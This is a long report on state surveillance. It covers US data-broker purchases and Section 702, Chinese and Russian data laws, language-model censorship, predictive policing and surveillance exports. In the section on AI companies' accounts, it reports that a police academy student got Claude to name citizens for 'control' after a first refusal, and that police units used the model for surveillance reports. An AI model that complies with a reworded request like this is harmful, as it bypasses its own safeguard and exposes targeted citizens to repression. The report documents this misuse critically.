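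*Chatrie* still makes warrantless purchases harder to defend. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that if using an app does not count as sharing your movements with the government, it makes little sense that paying for the data would change that. Much of Kagan's reasoning applies to purchases too, since data from a broker is also revealing and few people mean to share it. But she also relied on the fact that Google's users consult their Location History like a diary and think of it as theirs, and people don't use the records held by a broker such as Venntel in that way. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, relied on property rights, noting that Chatrie could edit and delete his records under his agreement with Google. Most people have no agreement with a broker and don't know which brokers hold their data.

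Laperruque and Ringrose expect litigation to take years and want Congress to act first.

### "Anyone can buy it"

Defenders of government data purchases say that anyone can buy the data, so police should not be the only ones who need a judge's permission to look at it. In 2021 a Catholic publication used commercial location data to link a priest's phone to gay bars, and he resigned. Foreign governments can buy the data too, as Hungary and El Salvador did with Webloc, so a ban on purchases by American agencies would not take it off the market. Penlink says its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking.

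One reply is that a government can do more with the same data than other buyers. An advertiser can't raid a house or deport its occupants. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compares the government's buying data to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison is partly circular, because everyone agrees that a landlord may not sell access to a tenant's home, while American law generally lets brokers sell location data.

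The argument about foreign buyers seems to me a better case for restricting sales than for letting agencies buy the data too. A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 already bars companies from selling bulk location data on Americans to China, Russia and four other countries, though a buyer elsewhere could pass it on.

A warrant requirement would still let police use the data when they could convince a judge, but it would end some uses altogether. Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman who supports reform, says police would never get a warrant for such a broad sweep. If sweeps solve serious crimes, losing them would be a real drawback, but the agencies have published little evidence of how often that happens.

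Britain regulates how its intelligence agencies keep data as well as how they acquire it. They generally need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and examine a bulk dataset about people, even if they bought it. This rule does not cover ordinary police forces.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Congress has tied the debate over data purchases to a larger one about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the procedures once a year but not the individual targets, who numbered an estimated 349,823 in 2025.

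Americans who write to a target also end up in the database, and the FBI can search for them there without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The official report calls the increase from 2024 to 2025 slight, though it was 34 percent. In 2025 a federal court in New York became the first to hold that such searches require a warrant unless an established exception applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The government's power to make these searches without a warrant now depends partly on an appeal.

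The statute expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on reforms. Collection has continued because the court had renewed its approval in March, and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, expects that to happen in March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

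Supporters say the loss would be severe. Section 702 contributes to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee (HPSCI Minority). That percentage shows how widely analysts use the material, but not how many of those articles needed warrantless searches for Americans, which reformers want to restrict.

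Several bills were pending in late 2026. One would restore Section 702 unchanged, and another would add a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also require warrants for buying data from brokers. An earlier bill against such purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in 2024 but never got a vote in the Senate.

Some supporters of Section 702 hoped to renew it before January by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wanted to act before the newly elected Congress arrived, because after that "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defence bill and asked Congress to end warrantless purchases. Senator Ron Wyden, who has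 sought reform for years, said he had never felt so close to achieving it (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The question was still open in early December.

These warrant proposals would do little for foreigners outside the United States. The government could still target them under Section 702, because the warrant would cover only searches about Americans.

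### What the law requires in China and Russia

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must give technical help to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires those agencies to follow "strict" approval procedures when they collect data, and requires companies to cooperate. It also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission.

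American companies must also comply with orders, but Chinese companies have no independent judge who has to approve a demand or could hear an appeal against it. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the intelligence law is narrower than its critics claim, but that its wording hardly matters because the authorities could get what they want without it.

In Russia, the state can get data from phone and internet companies without asking them for it. Under the country's interception system, SORM, these companies must install equipment that gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) a direct connection to their networks, usually at their own expense. Officers are supposed to get a court order but don't have to show it to the company, which can't see whom the FSB is watching. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that this arrangement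 made the system particularly prone to abuse. A 2016 law also requires companies to store the content of messages and calls for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for as long as three years.

### Can a Chinese company say no?

Chinese companies have resisted some requests. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Tencent and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit bureau backed by the central bank. Both had commercial reasons to refuse, since the data helped them decide whom to lend to. Two years later, after regulators had stopped Ant's stock market listing and ordered it to restructure, its consumer credit service began sending data to the central bank.

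In 2018 the ride-hailing company Didi asked police in Yueqing for official paperwork before giving them the details of a driver whose passenger was missing. The driver had murdered her, and Didi apologised after a public outcry.

So Chinese firms can sometimes refuse an official. But these requests came from a credit bureau and local police, and both companies eventually complied. I know of no Chinese company that has openly refused a demand from the state security ministry or challenged one in court. Secrecy rules would hide some refusals, but a company that expected to win in court would have little reason to keep its refusal quiet.

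American firms can sue, but they often lose. Yahoo fought an order under the law that preceded Section 702, and in 2008 the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost and complied. The case matters again because the court held that it could enforce such orders even after the underlying law had expired.

Apple did better in 2016, when it refused to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. Like Anthropic in its later dispute with the Pentagon, Apple was refusing to supply a capability, which is easier to defend than withholding records it already has.

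Companies can also bargain over how much data they hand over. In the *Chatrie* investigation, officers first wanted further data and account details for all 19 phones, which the warrant allowed, and they shortened the list only because Google insisted. That gave ten people some protection, but it came from a company's policy, and a broker that sells data has no such reason to limit what it provides.

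A company can resist a demand for data more reliably if it has none to hand over. When a grand jury demanded records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, the company could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected. Most services keep much more. Even a provider that can't read its users' messages may have their account details and a log of when they connected.

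## Reading messages and predicting trouble

Someone who obtains a million messages still has to find the few that matter. The oldest automated method is a keyword filter, which compares each message with a list of words and flags any match. A filter for "bomb" flags a review that calls a film a bomb, but misses a plotter who uses a code phrase such as "the cake is ready". Chinese internet users have evaded such filters for years with puns, misspellings and pictures of text.

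A large language model can instead follow an instruction such as "flag complaints about local officials, including indirect ones". In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset with instructions for a language model to flag political satire, including historical analogies about current leaders. One item used the proverb "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which describes followers deserting a powerful man once he loses his position. A keyword list would have no reason to include "tree" or "monkeys". According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the dataset contained 133,000 items and had 38 categories for sorting them. The dataset is good evidence of what its makers wanted a model to catch, but not of how often the model succeeded.

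### From a post to a report

Software first collects the posts, and a model then classifies them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who gave the company's Claude model about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. People review the serious or doubtful cases, and a model can draft the report that goes to a censor or police supervisor.

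Suppose a platform receives ten million posts a day and each reviewer can read 480 in an eight-hour shift, at one a minute. Reading every post would take about 20,800 reviewers. If a model flags only one post in 1,000 for review, 21 reviewers are enough. These reviewers don't see the posts the model missed, and the people who check Queensland's traffic photographs have the same limitation.

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so small companies need censorship tools and large ones sell them. Ryan and colleagues describe a Tencent service that checks text, images, audio and video for other companies. It also checks nicknames and group messages in workplace chats, and it gives users risk scores, with heavier penalties for repeat offenders. Baidu's version can block a post, slow its spread or hold it for review, depending on how likely the post is to break a rule.

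According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), human reviewers did most of this work in the early days of China's internet. Companies still hire them to judge satire and coded language. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found that the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 renminbi a month, or about $420 to $840. Some employers asked for "political acumen". The reviewers also report the model's mistakes so that engineers can improve it, and some may eventually lose their jobs as a result. But the Party keeps changing its limits, and somebody has to notice that a harmless phrase has become sensitive before anyone can set the model to look for it.

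### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

Commercial Chinese language models handle minority languages poorly because serving their speakers brings in little money. China has about six million Tibetans, not all of whom read Tibetan. The state is therefore funding the work. In 2023 the education ministry established a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. According to Ryan and colleagues, the laboratory aims to create a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse posts, pictures and videos, follow topics and give early warnings. It also plans to monitor these languages in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

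Speech is harder to search than text, especially in dialect. At a police technology conference in Beijing, a representative of the Chinese company iFlytek said its software recognised 202 Chinese dialects and could infer when someone was talking indirectly about a crime. Wang notes in *China's security state sells an AI dream* that it was hard to tell which products on show worked.

Police already punish people for posting in these languages. They arrested 97 Tibetans in 2025 over livestreams and videos in Tibetan, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026). The campaign took 27 special task forces. Software that understood Tibetan would let fewer officers check far more videos.

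### What AI companies found in their own accounts

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its language models, so police can run them on their own computers. Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had done so. In Weiyuan county, Gansu, police said their system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles to help deploy officers. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are at a fairly early stage. The announcements are weak evidence of what officers do with the model every day.

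American AI companies can give more detail because they can see what their customers type. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend protests abroad about human rights in China. The users claimed to have sent their findings to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. The code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, a model that Meta lets people download, so banning the accounts from ChatGPT would not have stopped the tool from running.

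Another user asked ChatGPT to draft a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025). OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool.

The accounts Anthropic banned between December 2025 and August 2026 are better evidence of routine use:

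- A Chinese city's cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.
- A police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean keeping them from petitioning, summoning them for coercive interviews or monitoring them closely. Claude refused at first, but complied after the student changed the request.
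- An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts, or one for every 4,000 tweets.

These are the cases Anthropic found most notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such use is. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). He added that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic obstructed them.

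Klein's distinction may not last. One Chinese office that gathered intelligence on religious groups had replaced many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month, on targets ranging from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. An office with only human analysts would have had to leave out many of the less important people.

### Cameras that raise an alarm

The camera upgrades that Olcott reported in the Financial Times in 2026 both search footage and detect behaviour. Older behaviour detection mostly applies fixed rules to the footage. Software finds the people in each frame and follows them to the next, then raises an alarm if, say, more than 50 people gather in a marked area or one person stays there for ten minutes. Newer models can compare a picture with a sentence, so a user can describe an event instead of asking an engineer to program a rule. Hikvision also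 sells this feature to ordinary businesses, which can set an alarm for "a person riding a motorcycle", according to the trade publication asmag.

The products Olcott describes can raise alarms for erratic driving, growing crowds, unauthorised entry and signs that someone may be suicidal, such as lingering by a bridge. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 renminbi ($760) per camera. Police in Datong asked for cameras that could identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. The first installations were mostly in crowded city areas, including around government buildings and military sites.

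ChinaFile found that officials were already buying cameras for schools, hospitals and government offices that would trigger an alarm at an "abnormal crowd gathering". Industry executives told Olcott that the upgrades saved police in Hangzhou a lot of time, which is plausible for searching footage. Predicting unrest is much harder. A camera can detect a crowd once it starts to form, but people planning a protest look like anyone else.

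### Patents for predicting people

For predictions about individuals, Chinese institutions have proposed adding data from outside the camera's view. A law university in Chongqing designed a system to assess petitioners. As China Media Project describes the patent, it treats people as high risk if they:

- post inflammatory comments more than three times in a month
- have had no steady job for over a year, or have no social security
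- are homeless
- reportedly have not left home for seven days or more

Sensors in the rooms where petitioners meet officials would also detect signs of strong emotion. Petitioners could meet some of these criteria because of the original grievance. A person who petitions over an illegal eviction may be homeless because of it, and the system would count the homelessness as a reason to warn the police.

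A patent describes an invention that somebody wants to protect, but it doesn't show that anyone has deployed it. China Media Project leaves open whether police will ever use these systems.

Geedge Networks, which sells internet censorship equipment, had at least begun research on real data. In leaked files, *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) found evidence of a monitoring system that combined internet traffic with location data. Benson said, in comments relayed by NDTV, that Geedge's researchers were trying to predict what people would do next and with whom. This does not show that their predictions were accurate.

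### Social credit is mostly records and blacklists

China has no national system that gives each citizen a single score, although many in the West picture an AI that watches everything people do and scores them on it. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* distinguishes four kinds of scheme: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government financial credit register, commercial credit scores, and city programmes that reward and punish behaviour. Only 19 of about 330 cities (under 6 percent) have a programme of the last kind.

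China's national social credit system works mainly through blacklists. Brookings' *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real* explains that people and companies are blacklisted for specific, relatively serious offences such as fraud or heavy pollution. The best-known list, which a court can compile without any AI, covers people who have ignored a court order to pay a debt.

City programmes give scores largely under written rules. In Rongcheng, in eastern China, residents started with 1,000 points, and officials added points for good deeds and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. Algorithms matter more in commercial scores, which companies use to predict whether a customer will repay. Some authorities also score companies to decide how closely to supervise them. MERICS's *China's social credit score* notes that Alibaba had the highest possible score in its home province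 despite its monopolistic behaviour.

The blacklists can still do serious harm, and some city schemes intrude on private life. But a writer on the legal site Verfassungsblog warns against using social credit as a stand-in for all Chinese data surveillance. The IJOP in Xinjiang was a separate system with much worse consequences.

### Reading visa applicants' posts

Since 2019 the United States has made most visa applicants list the social media accounts they have used in the past five years. In 2025 it told students, and later skilled workers on H-1B visas, to make their profiles public. It then extended this requirement to foreign journalists and to professionals from Canada and Mexico (IANS, 2026, *US expands social media checks for visas*). The State Department would not confirm the details when the plan for this extension leaked in August (Lewis, 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign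 journalists applying for visas*). The extension took effect on 1 October (Morales, 2026, *U.S. Tightens Social Media Checks for Visa Applicants*).

The government also monitors people already in the country. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. ICE has bought software from Zignal Labs, which says it can analyse more than eight billion posts a day.

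Earlier attempts to screen people through social media found little. In 2016 the US citizenship agency reviewed a trial on refugees and concluded that their social media accounts showed no clear links to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats. Internal documents made public in 2023 showed that intelligence officials thought collecting visa applicants' account names had added "no value" to screening for terrorism.

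Language models have since made it much cheaper to translate and read posts, but a dangerous applicant can still delete an account or leave it off the form. In 2017 ICE sought software to predict whether a visitor would contribute to society or commit a crime. Fifty-four experts objected that no software could reliably do this, and ICE dropped the idea the following year. Since 2025, consular officers have also had instructions to look for signs of hostility towards American culture and institutions, and software can find such opinions much more easily than it can find terrorists.

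### Chicago, Los Angeles and Britain

Predictive policing in democracies has been used to forecast both where crime will happen and who will be involved. PredPol, an American program, used the type, time and location of past crimes to choose small squares on a map for extra patrols, because one burglary often leads to another nearby. In 2015 George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded the PredPol company, published trials in which the method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, the researchers linked patrols that followed its forecasts to an average 7.4 percent reduction in crime.

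The Markup, an American news site, later checked 23,631 of the program's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5 percent. Both findings can be true because a burglary in one small square during one shift is so rare that a program can do twice as well as an analyst and still be wrong nearly every time. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost.

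Lists of people did worse. In 2013 Chicago's police listed 426 people they thought likely to be involved in shootings. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had little guidance on how to help the people listed, so some may have used the list to find suspects. The city later gave risk scores to about 400,000 people. It ended the programme in 2019, and its inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

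In Los Angeles, a separate programme called LASER gave people five points for gang membership, five for a violent arrest, and so on, plus one point for each police stop of a certain kind. Being stopped could raise the score used to justify another stop. In 2019 the police department's inspector general found that 44 percent of the people the programme labelled "chronic offenders" had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The department closed the programme that year.

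British police forces gave up several systems for similar reasons. Kent Police paid about £100,000 a year for PredPol but dropped it in 2018 after failing to show that it reduced crime. Durham's tool for predicting whether arrested people would reoffend was right about 63 percent of the time, and the force stopped using it in 2020. A national project to predict serious violence at first reported accuracy of up to 75 percent. Developers then found a coding error, and the corrected figure for the West Midlands was 14 to 19 percent. An ethics committee refused to support the system, and police never deployed it.

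Predictive policing continued in Britain after these failures. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three quarters of British forces had used some form of it. Most had used systems that forecast where crime will happen. The evidence for these is better, though patrols can distort the data by recording more minor offences wherever they go.

### Scores at work and at school

Employers use similar methods on their staff. Insider-risk software raises a worker's score when several warning signs appear together, such as when the worker hands in their notice and then copies hundreds of files. Aware, an American company whose customers have included Walmart and Starbucks, analyses workplace chat messages for mood and abuse. It told CNBC in 2024 that its analytics tool did not name individuals, although another of its tools could in extreme cases.

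In Amazon's French warehouses, hand-held scanners recorded when a worker was inactive for ten minutes or scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The French data protection authority fined the company €32 million for this and related monitoring. An employer can dismiss a worker on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict someone.

Gaggle, a company that scans American pupils' messages and documents for signs of violence or self-harm, flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nothing to worry about, including more than 200 false alarms set off by homework.

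### One hundred plotters among ten million people

Suppose police test ten million people, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. The test flags 99 percent of plotters and clears 99 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 99 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter. Checking them all would occupy 455 officers for a year if each check took one working day. "99 percent accurate" therefore means little on its own. A program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999 percent of these people, even though it would miss every plotter.

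The test still has some use, because it narrows the search a hundredfold and misses one plotter. That might justify a quick look at existing files, but not 100,000 arrests. A second test of the same accuracy would leave 98 plotters and 1,000 other people, and a third would leave 97 plotters and ten others. These figures hold only if the tests make independent mistakes, and a journalist who reports on terrorism might look suspicious in all three.

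The result also depends on how rare the target is, so software that is very poor at finding terrorists may be quite good at finding dissenters. If the police are looking for critics of the government, and 5 percent of the population are critics, the same test flags 495,000 critics and 95,000 other people. About 84 percent of the people flagged are then critics.

In a democracy, 99,999 false suspicions can bring lawsuits, complaints and lost votes. A state that does not have to answer for its mistakes has less reason to care about them. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the IJOP misidentified people, yet police had orders to follow it without question. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies the subject at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that AI surveillance does not have to be very accurate to have the desired effect, because people who believe they are being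 watched will think twice.

So the base-rate argument shows that such a flag is a terrible reason to punish someone, but a repressive government may still find it useful. False positives also harm that government, because its officers spend time on harmless people while a real plotter may go free. And if people think the police will flag them whatever they do, they have less reason to obey.

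## Who builds the systems and where they are sold

Police forces buy most of their surveillance software, along with the cameras and servers, from companies that often sell similar products to hospitals, shopping centres and foreign governments.

### How a Chinese police bureau buys a system

A bureau first gets money from the local government, then publishes a tender with a maximum price and a list of requirements. The bureau might ask for 200 cameras, facial recognition software and enough storage for 30 days of video. Companies submit bids, and a panel scores them on price, technical quality and past projects.

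The company that wins a police contract is often an integrator, which assembles a system from other firms' parts. State telephone companies such as China Telecom do much of this work because they already own the cables. An integrator might use cameras from Hikvision, servers from Huawei, recognition software from SenseTime and hard drives from the American company Seagate. It installs the system and usually maintains it for several years. A component maker can therefore supply the police without signing a contract with them.

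A state-owned defence electronics group controls Hikvision, which makes cameras, recorders and the software that manages them. Huawei supplies servers, storage and networks. Abroad, it sells these with cameras and a police command centre as "safe city" packages. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research group, counted 73 agreements for these packages in 52 countries. iFlytek started with speech recognition, and Ryan and colleagues identify it as a major supplier of language-model systems to Chinese police, courts and prisons.

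### Which countries buy from China

The best data on exports comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). The four economists started with 1,300 sources collected by the Carnegie Endowment, then searched the websites and press coverage of surveillance companies, including nearly 2,900 from a financial database. Software picked out likely deals and a person checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

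Rich countries buy more of most things, so raw counts can mislead. The economists therefore compared trade in facial recognition with trade in other advanced products, such as robots, and adjusted for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller. If China sold robots equally to democracies and dictatorships but sold more facial recognition to dictatorships, the difference would be specific to surveillance.

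| Average deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Relative to its sales of other advanced goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. The same comparison showed no such difference for American exports. Mature democracies still accounted for nearly half of China's deals.

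Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a large but not exceptional change, the chance of a Chinese deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The economists found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States or in China's other advanced exports. But the result is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the simplest analysis, and only just past it in those with more controls. Annual data also can't show whether the protest or the purchase came first within a year, and a city camera project can take months to negotiate.

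The measure of unrest is crude because it counts events in news reports, including investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The deals come from public announcements, so secret contracts are missing, and American firms may not announce sales to dictators. Leaving out the United States hardly changed the comparison between China and other exporters. The economists knew the price of only about 5 percent of the deals. Some buyers were private, and one deal was for a German security system for a bridge. The study didn't track how buyers used the equipment.

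Election quality declined in weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's move towards tighter control, and they don't conclude that the technology caused the decline. One of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 11 percent of the time.

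### A national firewall for sale

In September 2025 someone leaked 572 gibibytes of documents and software from Geedge Networks and a related Chinese research laboratory, MESA (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, *Geedge Cases*, 2026). Geedge sells governments equipment similar to China's Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Its foreign customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan.

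The equipment sits in the data centres of internet providers and uses deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of each packet of data as well as its address. An ordinary router reads only the address. Encryption hides the text of a message, but the name of the website often remains visible, as does the distinctive way a virtual private network (VPN) opens a connection. The operator can then block the connection or record who made it.

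Geedge's customers don't need their own skilled engineers to work out how to recognise each VPN. Geedge's staff had marked nine commercial VPNs as "resolved", according to Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. InterSecLab (2025), a research group that analysed the leak, argues that governments can now buy a national firewall instead of spending years building one. Customers also benefit from MESA's continuing research.

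*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines the leaked code, which no one had previously been able to do for a commercial product of this type. The leaked documents also show where Geedge installed its equipment. In Myanmar, the locations included the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider with investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

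### Pakistan's Chinese and Western suppliers

Pakistan's first national firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that Geedge supplied a replacement in 2023, after Sandvine pulled out. The new firewall also relies on products from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales.

Pakistan uses a separate system to intercept phone communications. The technology comes from the German company Utimaco and reached Pakistan through Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates. An official who enters a phone number can get the phone's location, calls and text messages. The official can also see which websites the person visits, but can read only the unencrypted pages. Phone companies must install the system to get a licence for radio spectrum, according to the IETF's *Shadows of control*,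 a set of slides on Amnesty's findings.

Amnesty says the government can use this system to spy on more than four million people at a time, but nobody outside the government knows how many it actually monitors. One journalist told Amnesty that after he published a story on corruption, officials questioned people he had called. He now goes months without speaking to his family because he fears officials will target them too.

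Niagara told Reuters that it follows American export rules and doesn't know who uses its products, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. Datafusion said it sells its monitoring centres only to law enforcement. This restriction offers little protection in Pakistan, where Amnesty found that authorities often ignore the requirement to get a warrant.

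### American companies and China's police

American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). The Associated Press investigation was based on leaked company emails, classified blueprints, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews.

The evidence is strongest for IBM. In 2009 it worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, a programme to computerise the national police. Two years later IBM bought i2, a program for analysing links between people, and it licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft then made its own version. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote. That software powered the IJOP in Xinjiang.

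IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police. Landasoft signed its contracts with those police in autumn 2015, so IBM's account and the AP's report that the IJOP grew out of IBM's product could both be true.

AP News' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025) covers many other suppliers:

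| Company | What the AP found | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Advertised a police laptop with "all-race recognition" in 2019 | Checks rigorously that it complies with export controls |
| Nvidia | Helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to cameras, until sanctions | Does not currently work with Chinese police |
| Intel | Partnered with a fingerprint company that sold to Xinjiang police | No technical work with that company since 2024 |
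| Thermo Fisher | Marketed DNA kits to police as suited to groups including Uyghurs and Tibetans | The kits cannot tell ethnic groups apart |
| Esri | Sold mapping software for a system that alerts police when listed people leave an area | Denied involvement |

The phrase "designed and built" fits the systems of the 2000s and early 2010s better than today's, because Chinese companies have since replaced much of the American technology. Supplying hard drives is also a less direct contribution than supplying policing software, but some sellers of ordinary components clearly knew what the police wanted them for. Seagate, for example, advertised drives for AI video systems that would help police "control key persons".

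Victims have little chance of testing such claims in American federal courts. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had customised technology that police used to find and torture them. Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the case by six votes to three (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*, 2026). It ruled that courts cannot create new rights to sue over violations of international law, so no court decided what Cisco had done. Scheffer (2026), who had supported the plaintiffs in a brief, points out in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that victims can still try state and foreign courts.

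### Export controls and camera bans

The United States banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban doesn't account for newer technology or for general products that police can also use. The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019 on security grounds, and added Hikvision, SenseTime, iFlytek and other companies that October over repression in Xinjiang. Exporters need a government licence to send American goods or technology to a listed company.

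Kang found that sales to China's police slowed considerably from 2019, though public outrage may have contributed as well as sanctions. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 50 billion renminbi in 2018 to about 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the sanctions, but it was clearly able to find other parts and customers.

The controls also have gaps. Companies under American sanctions can still rent American cloud computing, as Biometric Update points out. The US government also has a commercial interest in some sales, since it agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell H20 AI chips in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Twenty former officials and security experts objected that the chips would reach China's military and intelligence services. Nvidia said it had not designed the chips for police surveillance.

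Since 2021, EU rules have required a licence to export certain surveillance products if the seller knows, or the authorities warn it, that the buyer may use them for repression. The rules cover products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which leaves out most ordinary cameras. Phone interception is much closer to their intended target, yet the IETF slides cite trade data showing shipments to Pakistan up to 2024. Some of these may have been legal. Germany's export office acknowledged Amnesty's questions but did not answer them.

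Bans on Chinese cameras are meant to protect governments from possible Chinese spying. The United States has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision equipment since 2019, and in 2022 Britain told government departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites. These bans don't protect pedestrians from being watched, because officials can install another company's cameras instead. Global Voices argues that distrust of China merely pushes democracies to buy similar tools elsewhere, citing British police, who bought facial recognition technology that Israeli intelligence had used on Palestinians in Gaza.

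### Does the political model come with the cameras?

There is some evidence that China exports its political model along with its equipment. According to Lantern, Geedge planned to give customers worldwide the features it had developed for Xinjiang to stop people getting round censorship. Sellers may also help to operate the systems they sell. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

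The trade study suggests that the effect on elections depends more on the buyer than on the seller. Elections did not deteriorate in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI. In weak democracies and autocracies that bought surveillance AI during unrest, elections deteriorated about as much whether the systems were American or Chinese, though the American estimate is less certain. It seems more likely that governments already tightening control seek out these tools than that the tools lead them to tighten control. Buyers of Chinese cameras also do not get much of what makes surveillance so effective in China, such as courts that answer to the Party and officials who visit people at home.

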